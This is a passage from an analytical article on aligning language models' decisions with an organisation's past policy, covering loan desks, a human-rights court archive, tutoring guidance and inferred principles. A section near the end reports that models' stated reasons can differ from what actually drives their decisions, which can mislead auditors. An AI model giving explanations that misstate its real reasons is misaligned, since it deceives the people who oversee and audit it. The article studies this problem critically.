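> A long time in the current job is a weak indicator of approval.

This translation loses some information. The analyst has to decide where "moderate" ends and "strong" begins, and readers can't tell from the text that missed payments count exactly twice as much as the debt ratio. "High" is also relative to the desk's applicants. A debt ratio of 30% is high if the average is 20% but low if the average is 40%, so it makes sense to include the averages in the summary.

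### Comparing two sets of weights

The bank now runs the language model on the same files, with the outcomes hidden, and fits the same regression to the model's answers. Suppose the model's weights are −0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, so that it cares most about job tenure. The cosine between the two sets is:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(-2.0)(-0.5) + (-1.0)(-1.0) + (0.5)(2.0)}{\sqrt{5.25}\,\sqrt{5.25}} = \frac{3.0}{5.25} \approx 0.57$$

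The bank then adds the three-line summary to the model's input, runs the files again and gets −1.6, −1.0 and 0.8. The cosine is now 0.98.

| | Desk | Model alone | Model with policy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Debt ratio | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Job tenure | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Cosine with the desk | 1 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Approval probability, example applicant | 33% | 91% | 50% |

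The last row is for an applicant with an average debt ratio whose missed payments and job tenure are both one standard deviation above average, assuming an intercept of 0.8 throughout. The policy prompt removes most of the difference between the model and the desk for this applicant, but the model is still noticeably more lenient, even at a cosine of 0.98.

The intercept can matter more than any weight. It sets the cut-off for how good an application has to be, but the cosine doesn't measure it. For an average applicant, all three standardised cues are zero, so the probability of approval depends only on the intercept. It is 69% with an intercept of 0.8 and 6% with an intercept of −2.8. Two models with those intercepts and identical weights have a cosine of 1, although one of them rejects almost everybody. Differences in cut-off may partly explain why approval rates varied so widely among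 the models that Weller and Barkett tested on credit files. To convey its cut-off, the bank would have to add the desk's usual approval rate or some borderline examples to the summary.

### What the weights leave out

A regression can only find weights for cues that somebody has coded. On the German credit files, the equation that Weller and Barkett fitted to the bank's own decisions reached 71.5% accuracy on a set where guessing gives 50%. For the court, the AUC was 0.714. The decisions left unexplained reflect some mixture of inconsistency, missing cues and patterns that the equation cannot express, but these figures don't show how much each contributes. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of missing cues in other studies. $C$ averaged 0.03 where researchers supplied the cues and 0.13 where judges had to find them, which suggests that the judges used information the researchers did not have.

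The equation also weighs each cue separately and adds up the results, so it handles combinations badly. Suppose an analyst at the main loan desk samples equal numbers of applications for long and short loans from people in new and settled jobs. The desk approves 90% of each group except people in new jobs who want long loans, where it approves 12%. The best-fitting equation with one weight for long loans and one for new jobs gives approval rates of 99% with neither feature, 81% with one of them and 21% with both. A model that followed this equation would be too strict with someone in a settled job who wants a long loan. The analyst can add the combination as a separate cue, but must first suspect that it matters, and 20 cues make 190 possible pairs.

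Correlated cues cause a different problem. Suppose missed payments and the debt ratio have a correlation of 0.9 among the applicants. The desk puts all its weight on missed payments, and the model puts all its weight on the debt ratio. The cosine between their weights is 0, yet the two would rank most applicants similarly, because their scores also have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between their scores is the lens model's $G$, which equals the cosine when standardised cues are uncorrelated but can be far from it when they are correlated. *Error Parsing* warns that correlations between cues can affect $G$ more than the judge's weights do. A bank might report both, since $G$ describes agreement on its current applicants, and the cosine better indicates what could happen if the mix of applicants changed.

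When cues are correlated, statistical measures of even a single cue's importance often give conflicting results. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for using the weight on the original scale, such as the effect of one more missed payment, on the grounds that it does not depend on how the cues correlate. Such weights are also easier to put into a sentence. But they depend on the units, so a cosine calculated from them would change if a cue were measured in years instead of months.

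People who do equally well at a task can also have very different policies. According to *The Psychology of Linear Judgment Models*, many combinations of weights can lead to the same accuracy, so we should expect wide differences between judges. The bank's analyst should therefore estimate each officer's weights before averaging them into one policy.

### Guidance written by a language model

A language model can read the records without any coding. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used 700 excerpts, published by Wang and colleagues in 2024, from conversations between tutors and children in first to fifth grade. Every excerpt ends with a child's mistake and comes with two replies, one by the novice tutor in the conversation and one by an expert. In one excerpt, Mike had 4 cookies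 and ate 3, and the child answers that he has 10 left. The novice called it a good try and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their thinking into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the best that experts could do in their own words. They then gave GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts, as many as fit in its context, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. A second version of the request required exactly three steps. A third included no excerpts, so GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training.

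In the first experiment, GPT-4o replied to mistakes in 122 new excerpts, with either one of these four texts or no guidance in its context. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the team averaged the three scores. For the second experiment, the team recruited 500 adults with no experience in maths tutoring and kept 456 after exclusions. Each participant saw three worked examples, along with either one of the texts or no guidance, and then replied to five mistakes. The team measured how far the replies fell short of the experts' replies to the same mistakes, averaged over usefulness and caring.

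| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Three steps from expert interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by GPT-4o without excerpts | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Written from excerpts, three steps required | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Written from excerpts, free format | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The free-format guidance from the excerpts did best in both experiments. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with this guidance than with the text from the interviews, and the gap between novices and experts was 0.517 points smaller. Novices given this guidance scored about as well as the experts on average, although the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.784 to 0.607.

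Requiring three steps lowered scores by 0.093 points for GPT-4o's replies and 0.552 for the novices'. The published free-format version has eight steps, and the three-step version omits two of them: beginning by acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement. The lower scores may therefore come from what GPT-4o left out to fit the format. An organisation that fits its policy into a standard template runs the same risk of leaving out something useful.

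### How strong is the tutoring result?

GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first experiment and scored them, so any bias towards its own kind of prose could have raised the result. To check for this, Cho and colleagues had another model, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, score the replies again, and the pattern was similar. They also had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 replies. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the tutors' was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. GPT-4o therefore ranks replies of varying quality roughly as tutors do, but matches them more closely on tone than on teaching value. However, 40 replies are too few to show that tutors would notice an average difference of a quarter of a point between two kinds of guidance.

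The gain over the interview text was also mostly in tone. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.448 points higher for caring, 0.119 higher for sounding human and 0.170 higher for usefulness, though the difference in usefulness could be chance (p = 0.063). The novices' gap in caring was 0.818 points smaller than with the interview text, while usefulness showed no clear difference. About 60% of the novices' replies opened with a phrase like "Good try", compared with about 40% under the guidance that GPT-4o wrote without excerpts. Such openings are easy to imitate and may do little for the child's arithmetic, and nobody measured whether children learned more.

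The text from the interviews was also a weak baseline. It lists eleven strategies, such as giving a hint, simplifying the question or encouraging the student, but doesn't explain when to use each. So the title's claim goes further than the evidence, which shows only that GPT-4o's guidance did better than one framework that researchers had drawn from four tutors. Experts who set out to write instructions for a novice might have done better.

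Comparisons with other advice suggest that the excerpts contributed something. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general tutoring tips from two American university websites, its overall scores were not reliably lower than with the guidance from the excerpts. The guidance from the excerpts scored higher on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, but one set of tips scored higher on caring. Tips on teaching writing scored worse overall, even after the team replaced the writing terms with mathematical ones.

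The benefit of the excerpts is less certain with other models. The team repeated the first experiment entirely with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guidance from the excerpts again beat the interview text, but the three kinds of model-written guidance, one of which drew on no excerpts, did not differ significantly. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, guidance from the excerpts did worse than the interview text.

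The scores also rate the quality of the replies, whereas a bank wants rules that match its own practice. Guided by the excerpts, GPT-4o wrote replies that scored 0.675 points higher than those of the experts whose thinking it was supposed to capture. If it had reproduced the experts' practice, it should have scored about the same. GPT-4o may have mixed what it found in the excerpts with general ideas about good tutoring. That is welcome in a classroom, but in lending it would add invented clauses to the bank's rules, like the one about savings.

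### Questioning the staff

It may be worth having a model ask employees about what nobody recorded. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent (a language model that chooses its own next steps) to reconstruct the description of a data table by talking to employees. It starts with only the table's name and columns and an organisation chart. It asks a junior employee a question and updates its draft. Then it scores the draft from 0 to 10, lists the gaps and decides whether to continue with this person or try another. If somebody mentions a colleague who might know more, the agent goes to that colleague next.

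The team ran 864 simulations in invented companies of 20 to 200 people. One employee started with complete knowledge of the table, and pieces of that knowledge spread to colleagues as a disease would. In 94.9% of the runs, the agent's final description mentioned every column, often without the agent ever meeting that employee. In the 200-person companies, the agent reached that employee in only 14% of the runs and needed 36 contacts on average, counting repeat visits.

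We can learn little from these figures about tacit knowledge in a real office. GPT-4o mini played both the interviewer and the employees, and each simulated employee's knowledge was written in its prompt. Unlike the stocking shoppers, the simulated employees could not be wrong about their own reasons. Mentioning a column is also an easy test to pass. The agent scored its own final drafts 7.43 on average, but they scored 6.75 when the same scoring prompt included the true description. Zuin and colleagues report that they have begun using the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and that early results are encouraging, but they give no numbers.

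The method suits what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could state if someone asked the right person. A questionnaire about the whole lending policy would run into the same problems as other self-reports. An interviewer model could do better by showing officers specific files, especially those where the estimated weights fail to predict the decision, and having officers explain which factors the weights leave out.

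### Principles inferred from labels

Other methods have a model propose rules from recorded choices and keep only the rules that predict other choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this for pairs of texts in which a person has marked the better one. The name refers to Constitutional AI, which trains models on a list of written principles called a "constitution". The inverse method starts from the choices and searches for such principles.

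The method has five steps. A language model looks at individual pairs of texts and suggests principles that would explain why one was chosen over the other, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups principles with similar meanings and picks one at random from each group. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and marks whether it favours the first text, favours the second or is irrelevant. The software then discards principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by how many more pairs they get right than wrong. A bank could use pairs of one approved and one refused application, or change the marks to "approve", "refuse" and "irrelevant".

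When Findeis and colleagues left out the checking in the last two steps, results fell on every dataset and were no better than chance on choices that ran against the model's own tendencies. At the loan desk, checking would catch the invented clause about savings, because it would be irrelevant to every file. But the default threshold would also remove any rule about the desk's most distinctive habit, giving long loans to people in new jobs. These loans make up only 50 of the 12,000 files, or 0.4%, so the rule would fail the 10% test even though it is right 88% of the time. The bank would have to set the threshold much lower and accept more accidental rules, or look for rules in such unusual groups separately.

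The team reversed the choices in a set of human preferences to test whether principles can override a model's tendencies. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With principles inferred from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of new reversed choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. On the original choices, GPT-4o did slightly worse with principles than without. So if a model already decides much as the desk does, even a correct list of rules may not improve its accuracy, in which case accuracy is a poor test of the list.

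Findeis and colleagues also caution that the principles may not be the reasons people had for their choices. Several lists can fit the same choices equally well, and a short list leaves things out.

### From a list of principles to a decision

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. Suppose a bank's list tells the model to favour stable jobs, low debt ratios and long-standing customers, and to avoid people with missed payments. An applicant who meets the first three criteria but has missed two payments has three principles in their favour and one against. They would get the loan if the majority of principles decided it, but not if missed payments overrode everything else. If the list doesn't specify how to combine the principles, the decision will depend on how the language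 model combines them.

The team measured the effect by inferring principles with six models on three datasets and applying each list by several methods. A language model that read the list and then decided new cases agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. The language model matched the recorded choice in 64.5% of cases, while the majority vote matched it in 60.7%. The model's higher accuracy may come partly from its own criteria rather than from the written list.

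Different models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which text it favoured only 72% of the time. A single model gave the same answer on repeated runs 80.5% of the time, so randomness explains much but not all of the disagreement. A bank that extracts its rules with one model and applies them with another can expect some of this disagreement.

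An improved procedure, ICAI+, drops weak principles early and has a model rewrite middling ones based on where they succeed and fail. It raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%, and brought the majority vote's accuracy to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%. Both still got about a third of the choices wrong. Many different people made these choices between chatbot answers, so a single desk with a settled policy may be easier to describe.

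Organisations often write policies as flow charts. Clifford and colleagues prove that a chart that decides exactly by majority among $d$ yes-or-no principles, with $d$ odd, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A chart that goes through the principles in order of priority and stops at the first one that applies needs only $2d+1$, or 59. A flow chart therefore suits a desk with overriding rules, but a table of points would be better for a desk that weighs many small considerations.

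### Testing the rules on held-out decisions

Rules usually fit the files they came from better than they fit new files, whatever the method. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, the majority vote using the original principles was right 69.5% of the time on the data used to select them and 60.7% on new data. The bank should therefore set aside test files before any person or model starts looking for rules. The most recent 1,000 applications are a better choice than a random selection because testing on them also shows whether the rules have gone out of date.

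The bank should then run the language model that will make the decisions on these files several times with the policy prompt. It should compare the model's accuracy with that of approving everyone, the regression, the same model without the prompt, and the same model with only the rulebook. It should also compare it with a model fine-tuned on the older files to estimate the articulability gap. Finally, the bank should check the approval rate and the cue weights.

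Small differences in accuracy will be hard to interpret, because with 1,000 files and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Rare rules are even harder to test. A typical set of 1,000 files would contain about four long loans to people in new jobs, so the model could get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. The bank can hold back some of the 50 known cases to test these rules. It can also copy a file, change only the time in the job from eight months to eight years, and check whether the decision changes as it would at the desk.

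Removing one rule at a time shows which rules affect decisions. An officer should also read the files on which the model and the desk disagree, without being told which decision came from which, because some of the mistakes will be the desk's. If the bank rewrites a rule after seeing these files, it will need files that weren't used in the revision to test the new rule fairly.

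## Does stating the past policy bring a model's decisions closer to it?

Stating the past policy can bring a model's decisions closer to it, but the effect differs greatly between models and between kinds of decision. Weller and Barkett provide the most direct evidence. They used a court archive and a bank archive, and measured process alignment by the cosine between cue weights.

Weller and Barkett tested the models under three conditions. In the first, a model received only a structured profile of each case. In the second, it received the graded summary of the organisation's weights before the profile. In the third, they showed the model how the weights from its unguided decisions differed from the organisation's and instructed it to correct itself.

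### Fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights

The court archive consists of the 1,000 fair-trial decisions, all under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court had found a violation in half of them. Each profile listed the 45 yes-or-no features, grouped into nine families such as delay, access to counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models from American, European and Chinese developers decided whether there had been a violation in each case.

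| Model | Cosine without guidance | Cosine with the court's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 (gain not significant) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | no significant gain |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 (gain not significant) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.750 | no significant gain |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.710 | no significant gain |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| Mistral Large | 0.083 | no significant gain |
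| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.062 | no significant gain |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |

The two models that had been furthest from the court gained the most. The cosine rose by 0.906 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.682 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The only other statistically significant gain was 0.176, for Minimax M2.7, although the cosine rose for eight of the ten models. If the summary had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce three or more false positives only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

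GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 gained only 0.045 each, presumably because they had little left to gain. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 showed no significant gain, although they started near zero and had almost as much room to improve as Claude Haiku 4.5. An organisation therefore can't assume that a policy prompt will fix a badly aligned model. It also can't use price or general benchmark scores to choose a well-aligned one, because the unguided cosines followed neither. For example, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than the larger GPT-5.4, while the smallest model of the family came last.

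Five models came close to the court's decisions without any guidance, probably because they had learned a good deal about Article 6 in training. The court publishes its judgments, and lawyers have written about the article for decades. No public text describes how a bank treats long loans and new jobs, so unguided models would probably start further from the bank's policy, leaving more room for a prompt to bring them closer.

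### How strong is the court result?

GPT-5.4-nano started at a cosine of −0.211, which means that it tended to count features in the opposite direction to the court. It might have applied a different standard for fair trials, but it might also have misread the profile. For example, a model could take "counsel: yes" to mean that the defendant had a lawyer, when the feature actually records a complaint about access to one. A summary that calls the feature a strong indicator of a violation would correct this misreading, and the cosine would rise sharply even though the model had learned only what the feature meant.

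It would help to separate these explanations if the researchers assigned the court's grades to the features at random and put this shuffled policy in the prompt. A model that follows the text should move towards the shuffled weights and away from the real ones. If it moved towards the real ones anyway, the text would be helping in some other way, perhaps by making the model consider each feature more carefully. Weller and Barkett report no such control. The nearest equivalent is the test with reversed preferences in the study by Findeis and colleagues, where written principles moved GPT-4o a long way against its own tendencies.

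GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest unguided cosine, may have had an advantage because it also coded the features. If it coded ambiguous cases according to its own idea of a violation, the profiles would suit its later decisions. Any advantage was probably small, because Grok 4.1 Fast, from a different developer, had a cosine only 0.002 lower. Coding errors could still affect every model's result, because they also distort the court's estimated weights.

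Those weights describe the court only partly, since the equation behind them reached an AUC of 0.714. A cosine of 0.889 therefore measures closeness to an imperfect description of the court. An analyst could check how consistent the court's own weights are by splitting the archive in two, estimating the weights from each half, and calculating the cosine between them. If that came to 0.85, the best models would already be about as close to the court as anyone could measure.

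Process alignment also predicted output accuracy in this archive, with a correlation of 0.85. This figure pools 30 points, three from each of the ten models (one per condition), and points from the same model are not independent. Still, a correlation of 0.85 would be significant with only ten points. The greater problem is that the court's weights come from an equation fitted to the same outcomes that define accuracy, so a model that comes closer to those weights will usually get more outcomes right. The correlation confirms that the measure works as intended, but it is weaker evidence that aligning a model's process will give an organisation better decisions.

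### Small shifts on German credit files

The second study uses 600 German credit records from a well-known set of 1,000. Each record has 20 cues, including the length of the loan and the applicant's credit history and housing. Weller and Barkett tested five of the ten models on these records, and the five varied widely in how closely they aligned with the court.

| Model | Rated good, no guidance | Accuracy, no guidance | Cosine, no guidance | Cosine with stated weights | Cosine after feedback |
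|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 53.5% | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 48.3% | −0.033 | 0.207 | −0.082 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5% | 44.2% | −0.246 | −0.056 | −0.152 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 48.8% | −0.043 | 0.076 | not meaningful |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5% | 52.5% | 0.025 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The stated weights moved every model in the right direction, but none got above 0.21. Accuracy also stayed near 50%, far below the regression's 71.5%. The contrast is clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cosine rose by 0.682 with the court's weights and by 0.007 with the credit weights.

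DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar accuracy, but GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes would have cost a lender far more. The documentation of the credit files counts accepting a bad risk as five times as costly as turning down a good one. The models' figures imply that DeepSeek-v3.2 accepted 33 people, including 9 bad risks, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 408, including 209 bad risks. On the five-to-one scale, DeepSeek-v3.2's mistakes add up to 321 points and GPT-5.4-mini's to 1,146. Rejecting everybody would have scored 300, so neither model would have been useful as a lender.

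Two versions of the study give different correlations between cosine and accuracy on these files. Weller and Barkett's abstract for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports 0.15 and concludes that the relationship "collapses". The paper's second version, from June 2026, gives 0.77, or 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. The second version's result appears to be the later one, because Weller and Barkett describe its credit coefficients as corrected, and the workshop abstract combines the newer opening with the older figure.

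The newer figure fits poorly with the paper's main hypothesis. Weller and Barkett propose that process alignment correlates with accuracy where an organisation follows stable public standards, as a court does, but much less where its standards are contested. They write that a strong correlation in a clearly contested domain would count against this. A correlation of 0.77 is strong, and it becomes weak only if one model is left out. About 14 points from five models are too few to settle the matter. The cosines also cover a narrow range, from −0.25 to 0.21, which tends to lower a correlation even where the underlying relationship is the same.

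### The credit labels record repayment

The credit study has a more serious problem. Its "good" and "bad" labels record whether borrowers repaid, but Weller and Barkett treat them as the bank's past decisions, and the weights estimated from them as the bank's policy.

The files come from a bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. The statistician Ulrike Grömping investigated their origins and published corrected documentation in 2019. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in research on discrimination by algorithms, reports from her work that the bank had judged all 1,000 applicants creditworthy and given them loans. In the corrected files, published as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the label records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. Bad loans also make up a far larger share of the files than of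 the bank's real lending, because whoever drew the sample included extra ones.

In lens model terms, Weller and Barkett fitted an equation for the outcome (repayment) and treated it as the equation for the judge (the bank). The two can be very different. Suppose the bank lent to people in new jobs only if they had large savings. Those borrowers would repay well, so a new job would look harmless in the repayment data, even though the bank had been strict about it. Refused applicants would show this strictness, but the files include only approved ones, so nobody can recover the bank's policy from these files.

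Weller and Barkett gave the models a set of weights and measured whether the models moved towards them. This is still a fair test of steering with a policy prompt, wherever the weights came from. But the weights don't describe an organisation's practised policy or contested institutional values, so the study isn't evidence about how hard such a policy is to convey, or about those values.

Errors in the data may compromise the study even as a test of steering. Weller and Barkett cite the older *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Its code table describes several categories wrongly. For example, the people it lists as having "no checking account" had, according to Grömping's corrected table, at least 200 marks in their account or their salary paid into it. They repaid better than any other group.

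Such errors don't affect a regression, which would find the same pattern if the categories were called A and B, but they can affect a language model, which uses the descriptions. If the profiles used the 1994 wording, some of the safest borrowers would have been described as people without an account, and the models would reasonably have rated them as riskier. The policy summary might then have listed having no account as a good sign, which most lenders would find hard to believe. If the summary had said only that account status was a strong indicator, the models would have given more weight to a wrong description.

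Some of the results fit this explanation. The cues predicted the models' decisions with AUCs between 0.907 and 0.944, so the models were applying consistent policies rather than guessing, but those policies had almost nothing to do with who repaid. GPT-5.4-nano was right in only 44.2% of the 600 cases, nearly three standard errors below 50%. Chance would rarely produce a result that low, but a model that read important categories backwards easily could. The explanation remains a conjecture until somebody runs the same cases with the corrected descriptions. That experiment would be cheap, and a large rise in the unguided cosines would confirm the explanation.

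### Four explanations for the weak effect

Weller and Barkett discuss several reasons why a stated policy might fail to change a model's decisions. These reasons would lead to different results, so the existing figures can already provide evidence against some of them.

One possible explanation, that tacit knowledge doesn't fit into a prompt, could account for why a model that followed the summary perfectly would still disagree with many recorded outcomes. It can't explain a low cosine, because the cosine compares the model with the estimated weights, which the summary describes. The summary loses information only by translating those weights from numbers into "strong", "moderate" and "weak". If that loss were the problem, giving the models the actual numbers should bring them much closer to those weights.

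The models might also be unable to adopt any policy from a description, in which case they should fail with both archives and every kind of cue. DeepSeek-v3.2 comes closest to this pattern, with no significant gain on the court cases and a gain of 0.092 on the credit files. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano clearly don't fit it, because they moved far towards the court.

The cues predicted the credit outcomes slightly better than the court outcomes, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.714, so the credit task does not seem to have been harder in general. It may have been harder for language models in particular, but that would still need explaining, and misleading descriptions are an obvious candidate.

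The remaining possibility is that the models avoided applying weights they had learned to treat as discriminatory. Weller and Barkett have direct evidence for this explanation, but it accounts for less of the result than it might seem to.

### Weights on protected attributes

Anti-discrimination law restricts the use of certain facts about people, called protected attributes. Weller and Barkett examined two in the credit files: whether the applicant was a foreign worker, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. The combined entry made up 0.16 of the total target weights and foreign-worker status 0.13, close to ordinary cues such as time in the job (0.17) and housing (0.16). Without guidance, the models gave both protected attributes less weight than the target. When the prompt stated the target weights, the models' weights on permissible cues moved towards them, but their weights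 on the protected attributes did not.

This pattern is what one would expect if developers had trained the models not to discriminate. However, it can account for only a small part of the low cosines. Suppose a model matched the target on every other cue and gave the two protected attributes no weight at all. If the shares are measured as lengths, its cosine would be

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.16^2 - 0.13^2} \approx 0.98.$$

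If the two attributes' shares, which total 0.29, are shares of the squared length of the past policy's weight vector, a model that ignored both attributes but otherwise matched the policy would have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.29}$, or about 0.84. On this less favourable reading, a model that gave both attributes the opposite weight would still have a cosine of 0.42. The highest cosine in the credit study was 0.21, so most of the disagreement must come from cues that a bank may lawfully use.

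It is also unclear what the weights on protected attributes mean. Weller and Barkett take them to confirm that the bank relied on those attributes, but repayment labels can show only that some groups repaid more often than others with similar files. The group descriptions are unreliable too. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, the 1994 documentation reverses the foreign-worker entry, so fewer than 5% of borrowers would appear to be German. A summary based on that documentation would reverse the difference between foreign workers and Germans. The comparison would also rest on fewer than 50 foreign workers in the whole archive.

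Nobody can recover the applicants' sex either, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The old table labels both groups as female. A model that gave the entry little weight may have avoided discriminating against women, but it would also have avoided relying on a label that was wrong for many of the applicants it described as women.

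A cleaner test would keep the data and the stated weight the same but give the foreign-worker column a neutral description, such as whether the applicant has a second account at the bank. If the models adopted the weight under the neutral description but not under the original one, the reason would have to be the content of the attribute. An organisation could use the same method to find out which parts of its policy a model is unlikely to follow.

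### Feedback on a model's own deviations

Instead of giving every model the same summary, an organisation can tell each model how it differs from the organisation, for example "you give too little weight to missed payments". In the court study, six of the ten models improved with this kind of feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5's cosine rose by 0.755, slightly more than when it was given the court's weights alone.

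Grok 4.1 Fast had been among the best models without guidance, but feedback lowered its cosine by 0.346, to about 0.50 (p = 0.002). Telling a model to correct itself may do more harm than good when it has little to correct, because the instruction prompts a change whether or not one is needed. On the credit files, feedback helped two of the four models with usable results and hurt the other two, and the changes were all smaller than 0.1.

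The fifth was Grok again, which had rated 37.5% of the applicants as good risks without guidance. After feedback that this was too few compared with a historical rate of 70%, it rated 99.5% as good. With so few refusals left, Weller and Barkett could no longer estimate meaningful weights. The 70% was a poor target anyway, because it reflects how many bad loans were put into the sample. The bank had given a loan to everyone in the files, so Grok's 99.5% happened to be very close to the bank's real decisions.

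Feedback about approval rates can go wrong because a model that decides each application separately has no count of the others it has approved. An instruction to approve more people applies equally to every application, and the model has no signal for when to stop. A manager who gives an officer the same instruction can expect the officer to keep a rough count.

A bank that wants a particular approval rate could ask the model for a score from 0 to 100 and use ordinary software to set the cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes the approval rate without changing how the model ranks the applicants. If the bank adjusts the prompt instead, a trial on fifty old files would be enough to reveal an overcorrection like Grok's.

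### What models say they weigh

Weller and Barkett check a model by its decisions, although reading its reasons would be easier. They cite work by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, who found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drives its answer. A model may therefore mention missed payments and the debt ratio even if neither affected its decision. The stockbrokers also misjudged how much weight they gave each cue.

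A mismatch between a model's explanations and its decisions can mislead an auditor in either direction. The explanations may list all the right cues while the decisions depend on others, so an auditor who reads only the explanations will approve the model. The explanations may also mention an applicant's nationality when it has no effect on the decision, which makes the model look worse than it is.

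The policy prompt makes explanations even less informative. If missed payments are listed in the prompt as a strong indicator of refusal, the model will probably mention them when it explains a refusal, because they are in its input. The explanation may improve a great deal while the decisions stay the same. To find out how often this happens, one could have a second model record the cues mentioned in each explanation, estimate weights from those mentions, and compare them with the weights estimated from the decisions. Weller and Barkett propose this comparison but leave it to future work.

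Changing a single fact in a loan file can also test a model's explanation of its decision. If the model's stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's short time in their job, but the model still refuses when that time is changed to eight years, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

### Simulated buyers of health insurance

Models do better at following a description of a single decision-maker, which is a simpler problem than following an organisation's policy. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with three invented people who differ only in their tolerance for risk, set on a scale from 0 to 1. Alex (0) avoids risk as far as possible, Brie (0.5) is in the middle, and Chad (1) accepts it readily.

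Each test case described a household, including details such as its medical history and type of employment, and offered four insurance options. A cautious person might pay more each month to avoid a large bill later, while a risk-tolerant one would do the opposite. The team used a neural network to estimate the level of risk tolerance that matched each option, and determined the right answer for each person from these estimates. They tested the models on 1,000 cases, once for every person.

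The language models received a description of the person but none of the person's past choices. To make the answers more consistent, the team used a voting method that Hu and colleagues had developed in 2024 for medical triage. In that work, the descriptions covered attributes such as fairness and risk aversion. The model answers five times with the right person's description and five times with descriptions of the other two people. Each answer in the first group counts as a vote for the option it picks, and each answer in the second counts as a vote against it.

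GPT-5 chose the right option in 89.5% of cases and GPT-4 in 89.2%. An older kind of program that looks up similar cases, trained on a separate set of 5,000 cases, also scored 89.2%. A few sentences about a person therefore worked as well as thousands of examples, at least when the person's policy was a single number.

The study did not test the models without a description, but the results for Alex and Chad largely make up for this by showing that the descriptions changed the models' decisions. Alex and Chad are opposites, so the right answers differ between them, yet the models were almost perfect for both. A model that ignored the descriptions would have given the same answers for both and could not have matched them.

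Brie's cases were much harder. If GPT-5 had been perfect on the other two people's cases, its overall score would imply about 69% on hers. The older program did better on her cases. Mainali and colleagues suspect that ordinary language is part of the reason, because a moderate attitude to risk is difficult to describe without borrowing words from both extremes. The older program could take that attitude as a number, 0.5, and could have handled 0.4 or 0.6 just as easily.

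The voting method may also have hurt the results for Brie. Suppose three of the five answers for Brie favour plan B and two favour plan C. If the model also picks plan B in its two answers for Alex and plan D in its three for Chad, subtracting those votes leaves plan B with one vote and plan C with two. Plan C then wins, although most of the answers for Brie favoured plan B. A moderate person will sometimes agree with a cautious one, so subtracting votes can remove correct answers. Mainali and colleagues did not vary the method, so their results can't separate this effect from the limits of language.

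These accuracy figures are probably close to the best a description can achieve. The three people always decide by one attribute, and the description includes everything that matters. A real loan desk weighs many facts, contradicts itself at times, and has habits that nobody has described. Most desks are also more like Brie than like Alex or Chad. Calling the bank "moderately cautious" in the prompt gives the model little information, which is one more reason to include the approval rate or borderline examples.

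## Do past cases guide a model better than written rules?

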